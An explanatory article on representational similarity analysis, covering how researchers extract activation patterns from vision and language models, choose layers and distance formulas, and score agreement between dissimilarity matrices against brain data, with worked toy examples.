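# Representational similarity analysis for comparing a model with other models and with brain data

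## What representational similarity analysis compares

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the internal activity of two systems that receive the same stimuli. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. For each system, a researcher measures how differently it responds to the two stimuli in every pair. This gives one table of differences per system, and a correlation between the tables measures how well the systems agree. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the method under that name in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain measurements, behaviour and computational models to one another. It is still most common in human brain imaging, though researchers also use it to compare trained networks with each other.

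### Activity patterns in networks and brains

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit produces one number for a given input. A layer with 512 units produces a list of 512 numbers for a photograph of a cat, and this list is the layer's activity pattern for the photograph.

The values in a brain region's activity pattern depend on the instrument. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the blood's oxygen level, a slow and indirect trace of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels, so the pattern has one value per voxel. Electrodes inside the cortex can record single neurons, and each neuron's value is usually its firing rate in a short window after the stimulus appears. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields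 just outside the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond but mix signals from many places, so an EEG or MEG pattern has one value per sensor at one moment. The researcher can compute a new pattern for the next moment.

All of these instruments sample a region sparsely. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, say that electrodes or fMRI usually yield no more than a few hundred channels per region, and they advise treating the results as a lower bound on the information in the region.

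Comparisons between networks and brains mostly concern vision, and they often use two visual areas, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at an area called V1, then pass through a chain of areas towards the temple. V4 is roughly midway along this chain. IT is near the end, and its activity distinguishes whole objects and categories of object, such as faces and bodies. Much of the electrode data comes from macaque monkeys. For example, Koren, Andrei and colleagues (2019, abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*) recorded populations of neurons in V1 and V4 while a macaque judged whether two successive natural images were the same or different.

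### Why units do not match one to one

Comparing the activity patterns of two networks unit by unit doesn't work, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output of the network unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the available measures, that most measures of representational similarity therefore ignore the order of units. Reordering the units may not make them match either, because the layers can differ in size, and a property that drives a single unit in one network may appear in the other only as a weighted combination of fifty units.

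Matching individual units is even harder between brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, argue that no neuron-to-neuron correspondence can exist between individuals, because different individuals have different numbers of neurons. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*, compares the fine detail of a region's activity to a fingerprint, which is unique to each individual, and the region itself to the finger, which has the same function in everyone. The units of a network and the measurements of a brain can also differ in kind, since a voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons and an artificial unit is only loosely analogous to a single neuron.

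### Comparing relations among stimuli

RSA avoids the matching problem by comparing patterns only within each system. Suppose network A has two units in the layer of interest and responds to a cat with (3, 0), to a dog with (3, 1) and to a hammer with (0, 4). Network B has three units and responds to the same three stimuli with (3, 6, 14), (5, 7, 12) and (8, 4, 0). No unit in B is a copy of a unit in A, even after rescaling. The straight-line distances between patterns within each network are still easy to compute, and they can be compared between the two networks.

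| Pair of stimuli | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| dog, hammer | 4.24 | 12.73 |
| cat, hammer | 5.00 | 15.00 |

Every distance in B is three times the distance in A, so the two columns correlate perfectly.

The table of these dissimilarity values, with one row and one column for each stimulus, is called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). It is usually symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so *m* stimuli give *m*(*m* − 1)/2 separate values. Straight-line distance is one of several measures of dissimilarity. The formula used to score the agreement between two RDMs, here a correlation, is called the RDM comparator.

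If one thinks of each unit as an axis, every activity pattern becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units. The arrangement of these points is the representational geometry, and the dissimilarity matrix captures it. Rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement changes the activity of the individual units but leaves the distances alone. In symbols, for patterns *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ and any rotation or reflection *Q*,

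‖*x*ᵢ*Q* − *x*ⱼ*Q*‖ = ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖.

Reordering the units is a special case of *Q*, so their arbitrary order no longer matters. Adding the same pattern to every response also leaves the distances unchanged, and the correlation is unaffected by differences in overall scale, such as the factor of three between A and B.

Psychologists call this a second-order comparison. It sets the relation between cat and dog in one system against the relation between cat and dog in the other, whereas a first-order comparison would compare the two systems' responses to the cat directly. Because the rows and columns of every matrix correspond to stimuli, the method can relate measurements that have no common unit. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* computes matrices for the same 24 objects from fMRI responses, from EEG at single time points and from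 the layers of an artificial network, and then correlates them across all these sources.

The geometry contains more information than whether a system can tell two things apart. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw several hypothetical arrangements of dark and light dots, which stand for members of two categories. In one arrangement, the categories form two clusters, with every member still distinct. In another, all the members of a category fall on the same spot. In a third, the categories lie along parallel lines, with each dark dot opposite a light one. A straight boundary separates the categories in all three, so a classifier could sort the dots correctly in each, but the three dissimilarity matrices look quite different. Kriegeskorte and Kievit also point out that the retina already has all the visual information that any later brain region has. The format of that information changes on the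 way to IT, where, unlike in the retina, a simple weighted sum of neural activity is enough to read off an object's category.

### From Shepard and Chipman to the 2008 experiments

The idea is older than brain imaging. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that one should not expect an internal representation to resemble its object. The mind's representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this principle in the 1990s, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues credit him with the first use of similarity analysis on fMRI activity patterns.

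Researchers began comparing artificial networks this way because of a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts get their content from their positions in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two such spaces were the same, since their dimensions differ. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances between points do. They tested this on small networks that learned to sort light spectra into five colour names. They encoded the spectra in four ways and trained five networks on each code, starting each of the five from different random weights (a different seed, in current terms). Distances in the hidden layer, the layer between input and output, correlated above 0.87 among networks with the same code, and above 0.8 across three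 of the codes.

That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because those three codes already correlated with one another at the input, from about 0.6 for the weakest pair to nearly 1 for the strongest. The fourth code numbered the samples in order and was almost uncorrelated with the other codes. Networks with this code agreed somewhat less with the other networks, but their agreement is more informative because it could not simply have come from the input. However, the samples were ordered by colour, so their numbers still carried some information about the category.

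The experiment that made RSA widely known compared monkeys and humans. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed both species the same 92 images of isolated objects, which gives 4,186 pairs of images. The monkey data came from 674 IT neurons in two animals, recorded one cell at a time. The human data came from fMRI of four people, with 316 IT voxels in each. In both species, the response patterns for animate objects were separated from those for inanimate ones, and faces and bodies formed their own groups within the animate objects. This match could have come from the category divisions alone, so the team also looked within categories and found that the similarities among individual objects matched there too. About two-thirds of the images had a significantly consistent place in both geometries. The two least consistent were an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only images that the human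 subjects had described as ambiguous. The team also applied the same analysis to computational models.

Cell recordings and brain scans measure brain activity so differently that a measurement artefact is unlikely to explain the match. But both data sets are responses to the same images, so any property of the images that affects both brains can contribute to the agreement.

### How an encoding model differs

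The main alternative to RSA is the encoding model, a regression that predicts each brain measurement from a model's features. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) compare the two methods in *Representational models*. The regression needs a weight for every combination of feature and measurement channel. A layer of 512 units and a region of 316 voxels would require 161,792 weights, which the researcher must fit on one part of the data and test on another, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. RSA with a fixed model has no such weights and needs no training data. It uses the layer's geometry unchanged, whereas a regression can reweight the features to make the layer fit the brain better. However, an encoding model can predict how an individual voxel or neuron will respond to a new stimulus, while RSA predicts only dissimilarities between patterns. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte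 show mathematically that both methods rely on the same summary of the data, the products of activity between each pair of stimuli, and recommend using the methods as complementary tools.

### Geometry, features and decisions

A high RSA score means that two systems have a similar representational geometry for the stimuli tested and the layers or regions compared. Claims that the systems use the same features or make the same decisions each need their own evidence, although readers often infer both from a high score.

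Two networks can have similar dissimilarity matrices without sharing any features. For example, a stimulus set might show every animal on grass and every tool on a white table. A network that responds only to object shape would group the animals together and the tools together, and so would a network that responds only to the background, so their matrices could agree closely. The background is a confound here, meaning a stimulus property that varies with the property of interest and can produce agreement by itself. A better correlation formula does not remove the confound. The researcher needs stimuli in which shape and background vary independently.

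A feature may also be present in the activity without affecting what the system does. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte reserve the word "representation" for information that other brain regions use. They say that showing such use requires evidence that the activity causally affects later responses, which neither RSA nor an encoding model provides.

Similar geometries don't guarantee similar decisions, or vice versa. Many networks choose between two answers using a decision variable, a graded quantity that later stages compute from internal activity, such as a weighted sum of the units in a layer. Two networks might have identical patterns in that layer and still answer differently because their weights differ. Two networks might also label every image correctly with geometries as different as the clusters and the parallel lines above. According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks produce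 different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference, but similar outputs permit no conclusion about the representations. Finding out whether two systems decide alike therefore requires comparing their answers to each stimulus as well as their geometries.

### The steps of the procedure

1. Choose a set of stimuli and present the same set to both systems.
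2. Extract an activity pattern for each stimulus from a chosen network layer or brain region.
3. Compute the dissimilarity between every pair of patterns within each system, and assemble the values in a dissimilarity matrix.
4. Score the agreement between the two matrices with an RDM comparator.
5. Estimate the uncertainty of the score, and put further models (comparison models) through the same analysis to judge whether it is high, low or specific to the model of interest.

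## Extracting the geometry from a trained model

A trained network's dissimilarity matrix depends on the stimuli, the layer, how the researcher turns that layer's output into one list of numbers per stimulus, and the distance formula. Two researchers who start from the same network can therefore get quite different matrices without either making a mistake.

### How many stimuli, and how varied

Each pair counts once, so *n* stimuli give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct values. Three stimuli give only three values, which would fall in the same order in two unrelated matrices about one time in six. With more stimuli, a chance match quickly becomes improbable. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained vision networks to sort photographs into a few broad classes, then compared the networks with human and monkey visual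 cortex and with human judgements of similarity. The scores used 907 images for the human brain data (410,871 pairs), 5,000 images for the monkey data (about 12.5 million pairs) and 1,484 object concepts for the judgements (about 1.1 million pairs).

These pairs are not independent observations. Every distance involving a given image uses the same activity pattern, so an unusual response to one image shifts *n* − 1 distances. The sample size is therefore the number of images, 907, rather than the number of pairs.

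The variety of the stimuli matters as much as their number. With 100 images, ten from each of ten categories, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs lie within a category, so a score over all pairs mostly measures agreement about the categories. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a simulation of 20 points in five classes. They kept the class centres in place and shuffled the points within each class. The matrices from before and after the shuffle still correlated at 0.93, although the correlation over the closest pairs alone was −0.16.

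Real language models show a milder version of the same gap. Across 16 models and 10,000 sentences from the web, Wu and Khosla found an average agreement of about 0.53 over all sentence pairs, but only about 0.10 over pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours. They also tested deliberately narrow sets. Agreement was 0.33 on sentences that shared a grammatical form but differed in content and 0.50 on sets of paraphrases, compared with 0.48 on a varied set, so a narrow set does not always lower the score. The score depends on which differences remain among the stimuli and on whether several properties vary together, and are therefore confounded.

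Sometimes the researcher doesn't need to sample. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) studied networks that learned to navigate a maze by trial and error, and recorded the networks' activity at every possible position.

### Running the model

The model should receive inputs in the same format as in training. For a vision network, this means the same image size and colour scaling, and for a language model, the same tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that the model processes. The researcher also switches off dropout, a training technique that silences random units, because it would make the same input produce a different pattern on each run.

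Batch normalization needs more care because it rescales each unit's activity using a stored mean and variance, which may not suit a new set of images. Mehta and Bonner re-estimated these values from images not used for the reported scores, without changing any weights. They did the same for their untrained networks, so that badly scaled activity in one network could not explain a difference between trained and untrained networks. For ResNet-50, they used 512,000 of the original training images instead, because some of its channels occasionally produced extreme values that a smaller sample would have missed.

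Several free toolboxes automate parts of this process. Net2Brain (Bersch, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2022) extracts activations from more than 600 vision networks, computes the dissimilarity matrices and compares them with brain recordings. THINGSvision also extracts activations, but from a smaller range of networks. The rsatoolbox library computes dissimilarity matrices from activations that the user has already extracted. For a model that no toolbox covers, the common deep-learning libraries let the user attach a hook, a short function that copies a layer's output as the model runs.

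### Choosing the layer

Scores differ by layer because each layer changes the geometry it receives. Wu and Khosla gave one language model intact sentences and another model altered versions of them. In the first layer, putting the words in random order reduced the agreement between the two models' geometries only slightly, and paraphrasing reduced it more. A few layers later, random word order reduced agreement more than paraphrasing did. The early geometry seems to reflect mainly which words are present, and the later geometry reflects more of the sentence's meaning.

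Some studies choose the layer by a rule fixed in advance. Wu and Khosla used the penultimate layer for their main results, then repeated most of the analyses at other depths. Other studies search for the layer that agrees best with the brain data. Mehta and Bonner searched seven layers in their simplest network and all twelve blocks of a vision transformer, leaving out the final class scores in both.

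Searching for the best layer inflates the score if the researcher reports that layer's result on the same stimuli used to choose it. Suppose all twelve layers have a true score of 0.30, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twelve scores will average about 0.33. Neighbouring layers usually share some of their error, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The inflation also grows with the number of layers searched, so it favours deep models over shallow ones. Comparing two twelve-layer networks involves 144 possible pairs of layers, so the inflation can be even larger.

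The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of stimuli and report its score on another. For *S* subjects, Mehta and Bonner chose

ℓ\* = argmax over ℓ of (1/*S*) Σₛ ρₛ(ℓ),

where ρₛ(ℓ) is the score of layer ℓ for subject *s* on the selection stimuli. They then computed the score of layer ℓ\* on the reporting stimuli and kept it, whether or not another layer would have done better there. For the human judgements, they selected layers with 370 object concepts and reported scores on the other 1,484. All the photographs of a concept went to the same side of the split, because otherwise near-copies of the selection stimuli would have reappeared among the reporting stimuli.

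The selected layer can still vary between training runs. Mehta and Bonner trained each of their simplest networks from three seeds. Among the networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes, one seed led to the selection of a later layer than the other two, which widened the spread of scores for the human judgements. A reader who saw only the scores might have attributed this spread to the training itself. Plotting the score for every layer shows when the selected layer differs between runs.

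### From a layer's output to one pattern

Many layers end with a nonlinearity, a simple function applied to each unit separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Suppose two stimuli produce the patterns (−3, 1) and (−1, 1) before ReLU, which are a distance of 2 apart. After ReLU, both patterns are (0, 1) and the distance is zero. Mehta and Bonner recorded activity after the nonlinearity, which is a sensible choice because the next layer receives those values. Values from before the nonlinearity contain differences that the rest of the network may never use.

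A convolutional layer, the main type in many vision networks, outputs a stack of maps. Each map, or channel, shows how strongly one feature is present at each place in the image. A layer with 256 channels on a 12-by-12 grid gives 36,864 numbers. The researcher can keep them all in one long list, as Mehta and Bonner did, or average each channel over the grid, leaving 256 numbers.

Averaging a channel's responses over positions removes information about where a feature appears. Suppose a channel's responses across three positions are (1, 0, 0) for a cat on the left and (0, 0, 1) for the same cat on the right. The squared distance between the full lists is 2, but their averages are identical. Averaging suits a question about which features the layer detects, but it would be a poor choice for comparing the layer with a brain region whose responses depend on where an object is.

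Language models raise a similar problem, because they produce one pattern per token and sentences differ in length. A common solution is to average the patterns over all tokens. Another is to use only the last token's pattern, since in models that process text from left to right, it is the only one that can depend on the whole text. But this pattern also depends on which token comes last, so the difference between a full stop and a question mark may be mistaken for a difference in meaning.

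Averaging over every token can hide the differences between inputs. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, a small study of four models, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) at first averaged this way and found a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs. The cause was the first token, whose activity in the left-to-right models was so large, and depended so little on the input, that it dominated the average. He excluded it from then on.

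Length is a less obvious pitfall. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model the activity for each token as a shared direction *μ*, the same for all tokens, plus random variation of size σ in each of *d* dimensions. Averaging over *n* tokens leaves *μ* as it was and shrinks the variation by a factor of √*n*. Longer texts therefore end up closer to *μ*, and so closer to one another. For two unrelated texts of *m* and *n* tokens, the expected cosine similarity is roughly

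1 / √[(1 + ρ/*m*)(1 + ρ/*n*)], with ρ = σ²*d*/‖*μ*‖².

Mitra and Kumar's simulation used *d* = 4,096, σ = 1 and a *μ* of length 10, which makes ρ about 41. With these values, the expected similarity of two unrelated texts is 0.20 if each has ten tokens and 0.71 if each has a hundred.

The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of words in a sentence, but the effect also appears in real models. Earlier work had reported that models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar examined 164 programming problems with solutions in four languages. In four models, the ratio of the solutions' lengths alone explained between 52% and 75% of the variance in this apparent closeness to Python.

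Subtracting the average pattern over all stimuli from every pattern removes most of the shared direction. Wu and Khosla did this before computing any distance, as did Halvagal and colleagues. But straight-line distances still depend on text length. Under the same model of token activity, the expected squared distance between two unrelated texts is σ²*d*(1/*m* + 1/*n*), which falls as the texts get longer. Using stimuli of equal length avoids the problem for any distance formula.

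### When a few dimensions dominate

Some units in language models have far larger values than others. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) calls an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes massive activations, which occur only for particular tokens, from outlier dimensions, which are extreme for most inputs.

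The size of the largest activations and the share of variance held by a few directions differ so much between models that no general figure can replace a check on the model and layer in use. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model of similar size. In the models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components (the directions along which the patterns vary most) held 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder concentration in a different set of models, where the largest single dimension held about 9% of the variance on average and never more than 17%.

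The damage from a large value depends on whether it is constant or varies between stimuli. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero. Adding a third unit with the value 100 in both patterns raises the cosine similarity to 0.9999 but leaves the straight-line distance unchanged, because the third unit doesn't differ between them. If the third unit is instead 100 for one stimulus and 110 for the other, the squared distance rises from 2 to 102, and 98% of it comes from that unit.

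A unit with a large, constant activation harms raw similarity values more than it harms RSA. It pushes all the cosine distances towards zero, but RSA depends on their relative sizes. If the activation is large and truly constant, the cosine distances become almost exactly proportional to the squared Euclidean distances over the remaining units. A large activation that varies is worse for RSA, because the whole dissimilarity matrix may then reflect little besides that one unit.

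Such dimensions can lead to the wrong conclusion that training makes models less similar. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5-base using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score closely related to RSA. In the middle layers, the trained models scored at most 0.015, while untrained copies with random weights scored about 0.81. A measure based only on which stimuli are nearest neighbours gave the opposite result, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and about 0.05 for the untrained ones. He attributes the reversal to a few very large dimensions in the trained models, which is plausible, but he does not report removing them to see whether the reversal disappears.

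Removing or limiting the dominant dimensions is the natural test, and researchers do it in several ways:

- *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent negation, sets the offending dimension to zero in Google's Gemma models before computing cosine similarity, after finding that it substantially inflated the similarity between languages.
- *Latent Performance Profiling* clips the five dimensions with the highest variance to within three standard deviations.
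- *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain data, removes the leading principal components before RSA to find out whether a few axes carry the agreement.

None of these should simply replace the original analysis, because the large dimensions can be part of how the model works. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* traces the outlier dimensions in the last layer to a heuristic of predicting frequent words. A matrix computed without these dimensions describes the model less completely, though it may suit the researcher's question better. Reporting the score both with and without them shows readers how much the choice affects it.

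Conversely, dimensions with little variance barely affect the matrix. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tested how often RSA detects single dimensions of an object representation. RSA often detected high-variance dimensions, which captured broad categories such as food or animals, but it detected low-variance ones, such as whether an object is fluffy or orange, much less often. Rescaling every unit to the same variance would give low-variance units more weight, but it would also magnify units that hardly respond to anything.

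### Choosing the distance

Let *x* and *y* be two activity patterns, with values *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ for unit *k*. Let ‖*x*‖ be the length of *x*, the square root of the sum of its squared values, and let *x̄* be the average of its values across units. The formulas below apply to activations without measurement noise. Network activations usually have none, but brain data do, so they need corrected versions of the formulas.

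| Distance | Formula | Does not change with |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √Σₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² | a pattern added to all responses; rotation |
| Squared Euclidean | Σₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² | a pattern added to all responses; rotation |
| Cosine | 1 − Σₖ*x*ₖ*y*ₖ / (‖*x*‖‖*y*‖) | the length of each pattern; rotation |
| Correlation | 1 − Σₖ(*x*ₖ − *x̄*)(*y*ₖ − *ȳ*) / (‖*x* − *x̄*‖‖*y* − *ȳ*‖) | the length of each pattern; its average across units |

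Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two patterns, and it depends on both which units respond and how strongly. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the patterns. If one stimulus evokes the same pattern as another at twice the strength, their cosine distance is zero. The patterns (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) have a cosine distance of 1, even though both are almost no response. Correlation distance is the cosine distance after subtracting from each pattern its own average across units. It is therefore also unaffected by an equal rise in activity across all units, and it is the only one of the four that can change when the axes are rotated.

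Correlation distance subtracts from each pattern its average over units, whereas the centring described earlier subtracts from each unit its average over stimuli. Centring over stimuli does not affect Euclidean distances, but it changes cosine and correlation distances. Wu and Khosla used both operations, while Mehta and Bonner used correlation distance without centring over stimuli. A report that says only that the activations were "centred" is therefore ambiguous.

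Squared Euclidean distance ranks pairs in the same order as Euclidean distance, but it can also be split into parts that add up. If the units are divided into separate groups, the squared distances for each group sum to the squared distance over all units. The same holds for features whose directions are orthogonal (at right angles). If *x* and *y* differ only by *a* along one feature and *b* along another, Pythagoras' theorem gives a squared distance of *a*² + *b*². For example, differences of 3 and 4 give a squared distance of 9 + 16 = 25, whereas the plain distance is 5, not the sum of 3 and 4. A researcher can therefore build a matrix of squared distances for each feature, add the matrices together, and see how much each feature contributes to the total for any pair. If the features are not orthogonal, the squared distance includes an extra term, 2*ab* cos θ, where θ is the angle between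 their directions, so it can no longer be split into a separate contribution from each feature.

### A worked example with two toy models

Model A has three units and model B has two. Both respond to the same four stimuli.

| Stimulus | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| cat | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| car | (0, 1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| truck | (0, 1, 5) | (4, 4) |

For dog and car in model A, the squared distance is (3 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² + (0 − 3)² = 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. The second unit has the value 1 for every stimulus, so it adds nothing to any distance. In model B, the squared distance for the same pair is (2 − 3)² + (0 − 4)² = 1 + 16 = 17. Repeating this for all six pairs gives both matrices. Since each matrix is symmetric, one table can show model A above the diagonal and model B below it.

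| | dog | cat | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 1 | 18 | 34 |
| **cat** | 4 | 0 | 13 | 29 |
| **car** | 17 | 25 | 0 | 4 |
| **truck** | 20 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The squared distances for dog–cat, dog–car, dog–truck, cat–car, cat–truck and car–truck are, in that order, 1, 18, 34, 13, 29 and 4 for A, and 4, 17, 20, 25, 32 and 1 for B. The animals are well separated from the vehicles in both models, but in A the dog is farther from the vehicles than the cat is, and in B it is nearer.

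The other formulas change model A's matrix considerably.

| Pair in model A | Squared Euclidean | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| dog–car | 18 | 4.24 | 0.900 | 1.929 |
| dog–truck | 34 | 5.83 | 0.938 | 1.866 |
| cat–car | 13 | 3.61 | 0.859 | 1.982 |
| cat–truck | 29 | 5.39 | 0.912 | 1.945 |
| car–truck | 4 | 2.00 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

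The same activations give different distance rankings under different formulas. Dog and cat are the closest pair by Euclidean distance, but car and truck are slightly closer by cosine distance because their activations differ mainly in strength. Correlation distance changes the ranking more. Dog–truck is the farthest of all pairs by the other three formulas but the closest of the four animal–vehicle pairs by correlation, while cat–car goes from the closest of those four to the farthest.

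In model B, cosine distance fails for the cat because its pattern has length zero and the formula divides by that length. Correlation distance fails for both the cat and the truck, because each has two equal values and subtracting their average leaves only zeros. With only two units, any correlation that is defined must be exactly 1 or −1. Real layers have enough units to avoid this last problem, but a stimulus that activates no units after ReLU still causes division by zero.

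### What to report

Another researcher can rebuild the matrix only if the report states all of the following:

- The exact model checkpoint, the seed where there are several, and the numerical precision. Cárdenas Piepereit ran two of his four models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which may alter their activations.
- The full list of stimuli, how the researcher prepared them for the model, and which ones served to select the layer.
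- The candidate layers, the selection rule and the layer selected for each model and seed.
- The exact point of recording. In Wu and Khosla's analyses, the "last" layer of one plot and the "penultimate" layer of another differ by a normalization step, so their values need not match.
- The treatment of image positions or tokens, including any that the researcher left out of an average.
- Any centring, rescaling, clipping or removal of dimensions, in the order in which it happened. This includes random projection, a way of compressing long patterns while roughly preserving distances. Mehta and Bonner used it to select layers but returned to the full patterns for the RSA scores they reported.
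- The distance formula, with the treatment of patterns for which it has no value.
- The software and its version, and preferably the code and the matrices themselves, so that others can tell whether a disagreement began in the extraction or in the scoring.

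## Scoring how well two matrices agree

RDM comparators differ in which changes to the two systems leave the score the same. When the RDMs contain Euclidean distances, shifting or rotating a system's activity patterns never changes the score, and each comparator is also unaffected by some other changes.

This section uses the toy models from the previous section as its example. Their squared distances are 1, 18, 34, 13, 29 and 4 in A, and 4, 17, 20, 25, 32 and 1 in B.

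### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Call the two lists of distances *a* and *b*, and let *n* be the number of entries in each, here six. Their cosine similarity is

Σₖ*a*ₖ*b*ₖ / √(Σₖ*a*ₖ² · Σₖ*b*ₖ²),

which for A and B is 2,247 / √(2,507 × 2,355) = 0.92. Multiplying all the distances in one system by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged. Almost every comparison needs this, because the two systems have no common unit.

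The Pearson correlation applies the same formula after subtracting each list's mean, which here happens to be 16.5 for both.

| Pair | A − 16.5 | B − 16.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | −15.5 | −12.5 | 193.75 |
| dog–car | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| dog–truck | 17.5 | 3.5 | 61.25 |
| cat–car | −3.5 | 8.5 | −29.75 |
| cat–truck | 12.5 | 15.5 | 193.75 |
| car–truck | −12.5 | −15.5 | 193.75 |

The products sum to 613.5, and the squared deviations sum to 873.5 for A and 721.5 for B. The correlation is therefore 613.5 / √(873.5 × 721.5) = 0.77. Only the cat–car pair reduces the sum of products, because the two are closer together than average in A and farther apart than average in B.

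The cosine is higher mainly because distances are positive, and two lists of positive numbers always have a positive cosine. Even a matrix in which all pairs are equally far apart has a cosine of 0.81 with A, so 0.92 indicates less agreement than it seems to. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, suggest scoring such a matrix as a baseline.

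Adding a constant to every distance changes the cosine but not the Pearson correlation. This makes the Pearson correlation useful for brain data, where measurement noise can inflate all the distances by the same amount, but it also means the measure ignores how large distances are relative to zero, which may be how two models differ. For example, if one model puts members of a category at distance 1 and members of different categories at distance 2, and another model has distances 1 and 10, the Pearson correlation between their matrices is exactly 1. The cosine is 0.96 with two pairs within categories and four between, as in the toy example. When Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data from two models of this kind, the Pearson correlation did no better than chance at picking the right one, while the cosine could distinguish them. The cosine needs distances with a meaningful zero. Noise-free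 activations provide this, but brain data do so only after cross-validation, a correction covered in the next section.

### Rank correlations and tied predictions

Spearman's ρ replaces each distance with its rank. The ranks are 1, 4, 6, 3, 5, 2 for A and 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1 for B, and the squared differences between them sum to 12. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σₖ(difference in rank)² / (*n*³ − *n*) = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66.

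Kendall's τₐ (tau-a) compares every two entries of the matrix and checks whether both systems put them in the same order. It subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divides by the number of comparisons. A and B agree on 11 of the 15 comparisons and disagree on 4, so τₐ = (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data, so the two values are not interchangeable.

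Both rank correlations stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the distances. By contrast, taking square roots of the distances raises the Pearson correlation between A and B from 0.77 to 0.83. Rank correlations are suitable when a theory predicts only which pairs are farther apart, or when there is no reason to prefer squared distances to plain ones.

Tied predictions can inflate a model's score. A model that contains only the categories "animal" and "vehicle" predicts the same small distance for dog–cat and car–truck, and the same large distance for the other four pairs. The standard Spearman formula gives tied entries their average rank, and this model then scores 0.83 against A. If its ties were broken at random, its average score would be only 0.69. The standard formula thus favors models that make no prediction about the order within each group of tied pairs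 over models that do. Another version of Kendall's coefficient, τ_b, has the same flaw.

In τₐ, tied comparisons stay in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator, so the category model gets 8/15 = 0.53. The alternative is ρₐ (rho-a), the average Spearman correlation over all random ways of breaking the ties. No simulation is necessary, because

ρₐ = 12Σₖ*r*ₖ*s*ₖ / (*n*³ − *n*) − 3(*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1),

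where *r* and *s* are the two lists of ranks, with ties averaged. For the category model and A, this gives 12 × 85.5/210 − 21/5 = 0.69. No matrix without ties could give this model a higher score, so a value well below 1 doesn't mean that its categories are wrong.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) recommends ρₐ over τₐ because ρₐ is faster to compute and makes the noise ceiling easier to estimate. Estimating the ceiling requires finding the matrix that best fits a group of subjects. For ρₐ, this is the mean of the subjects' ranked matrices, but no efficient method is known for τₐ.

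### Entries that share a stimulus

Distances that share a stimulus, such as dog–cat and dog–car, also share its measurement noise, so their errors are correlated. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculated this correlation for the case where every pattern has independent noise of the same size and the true patterns are identical. The difference patterns "dog minus cat" and "dog minus car" share half their variance, so their correlation is 0.5. The correlation between the squared distances is the square of this, 0.25. Distances with no stimulus in common, such as dog–cat and car–truck, are uncorrelated.

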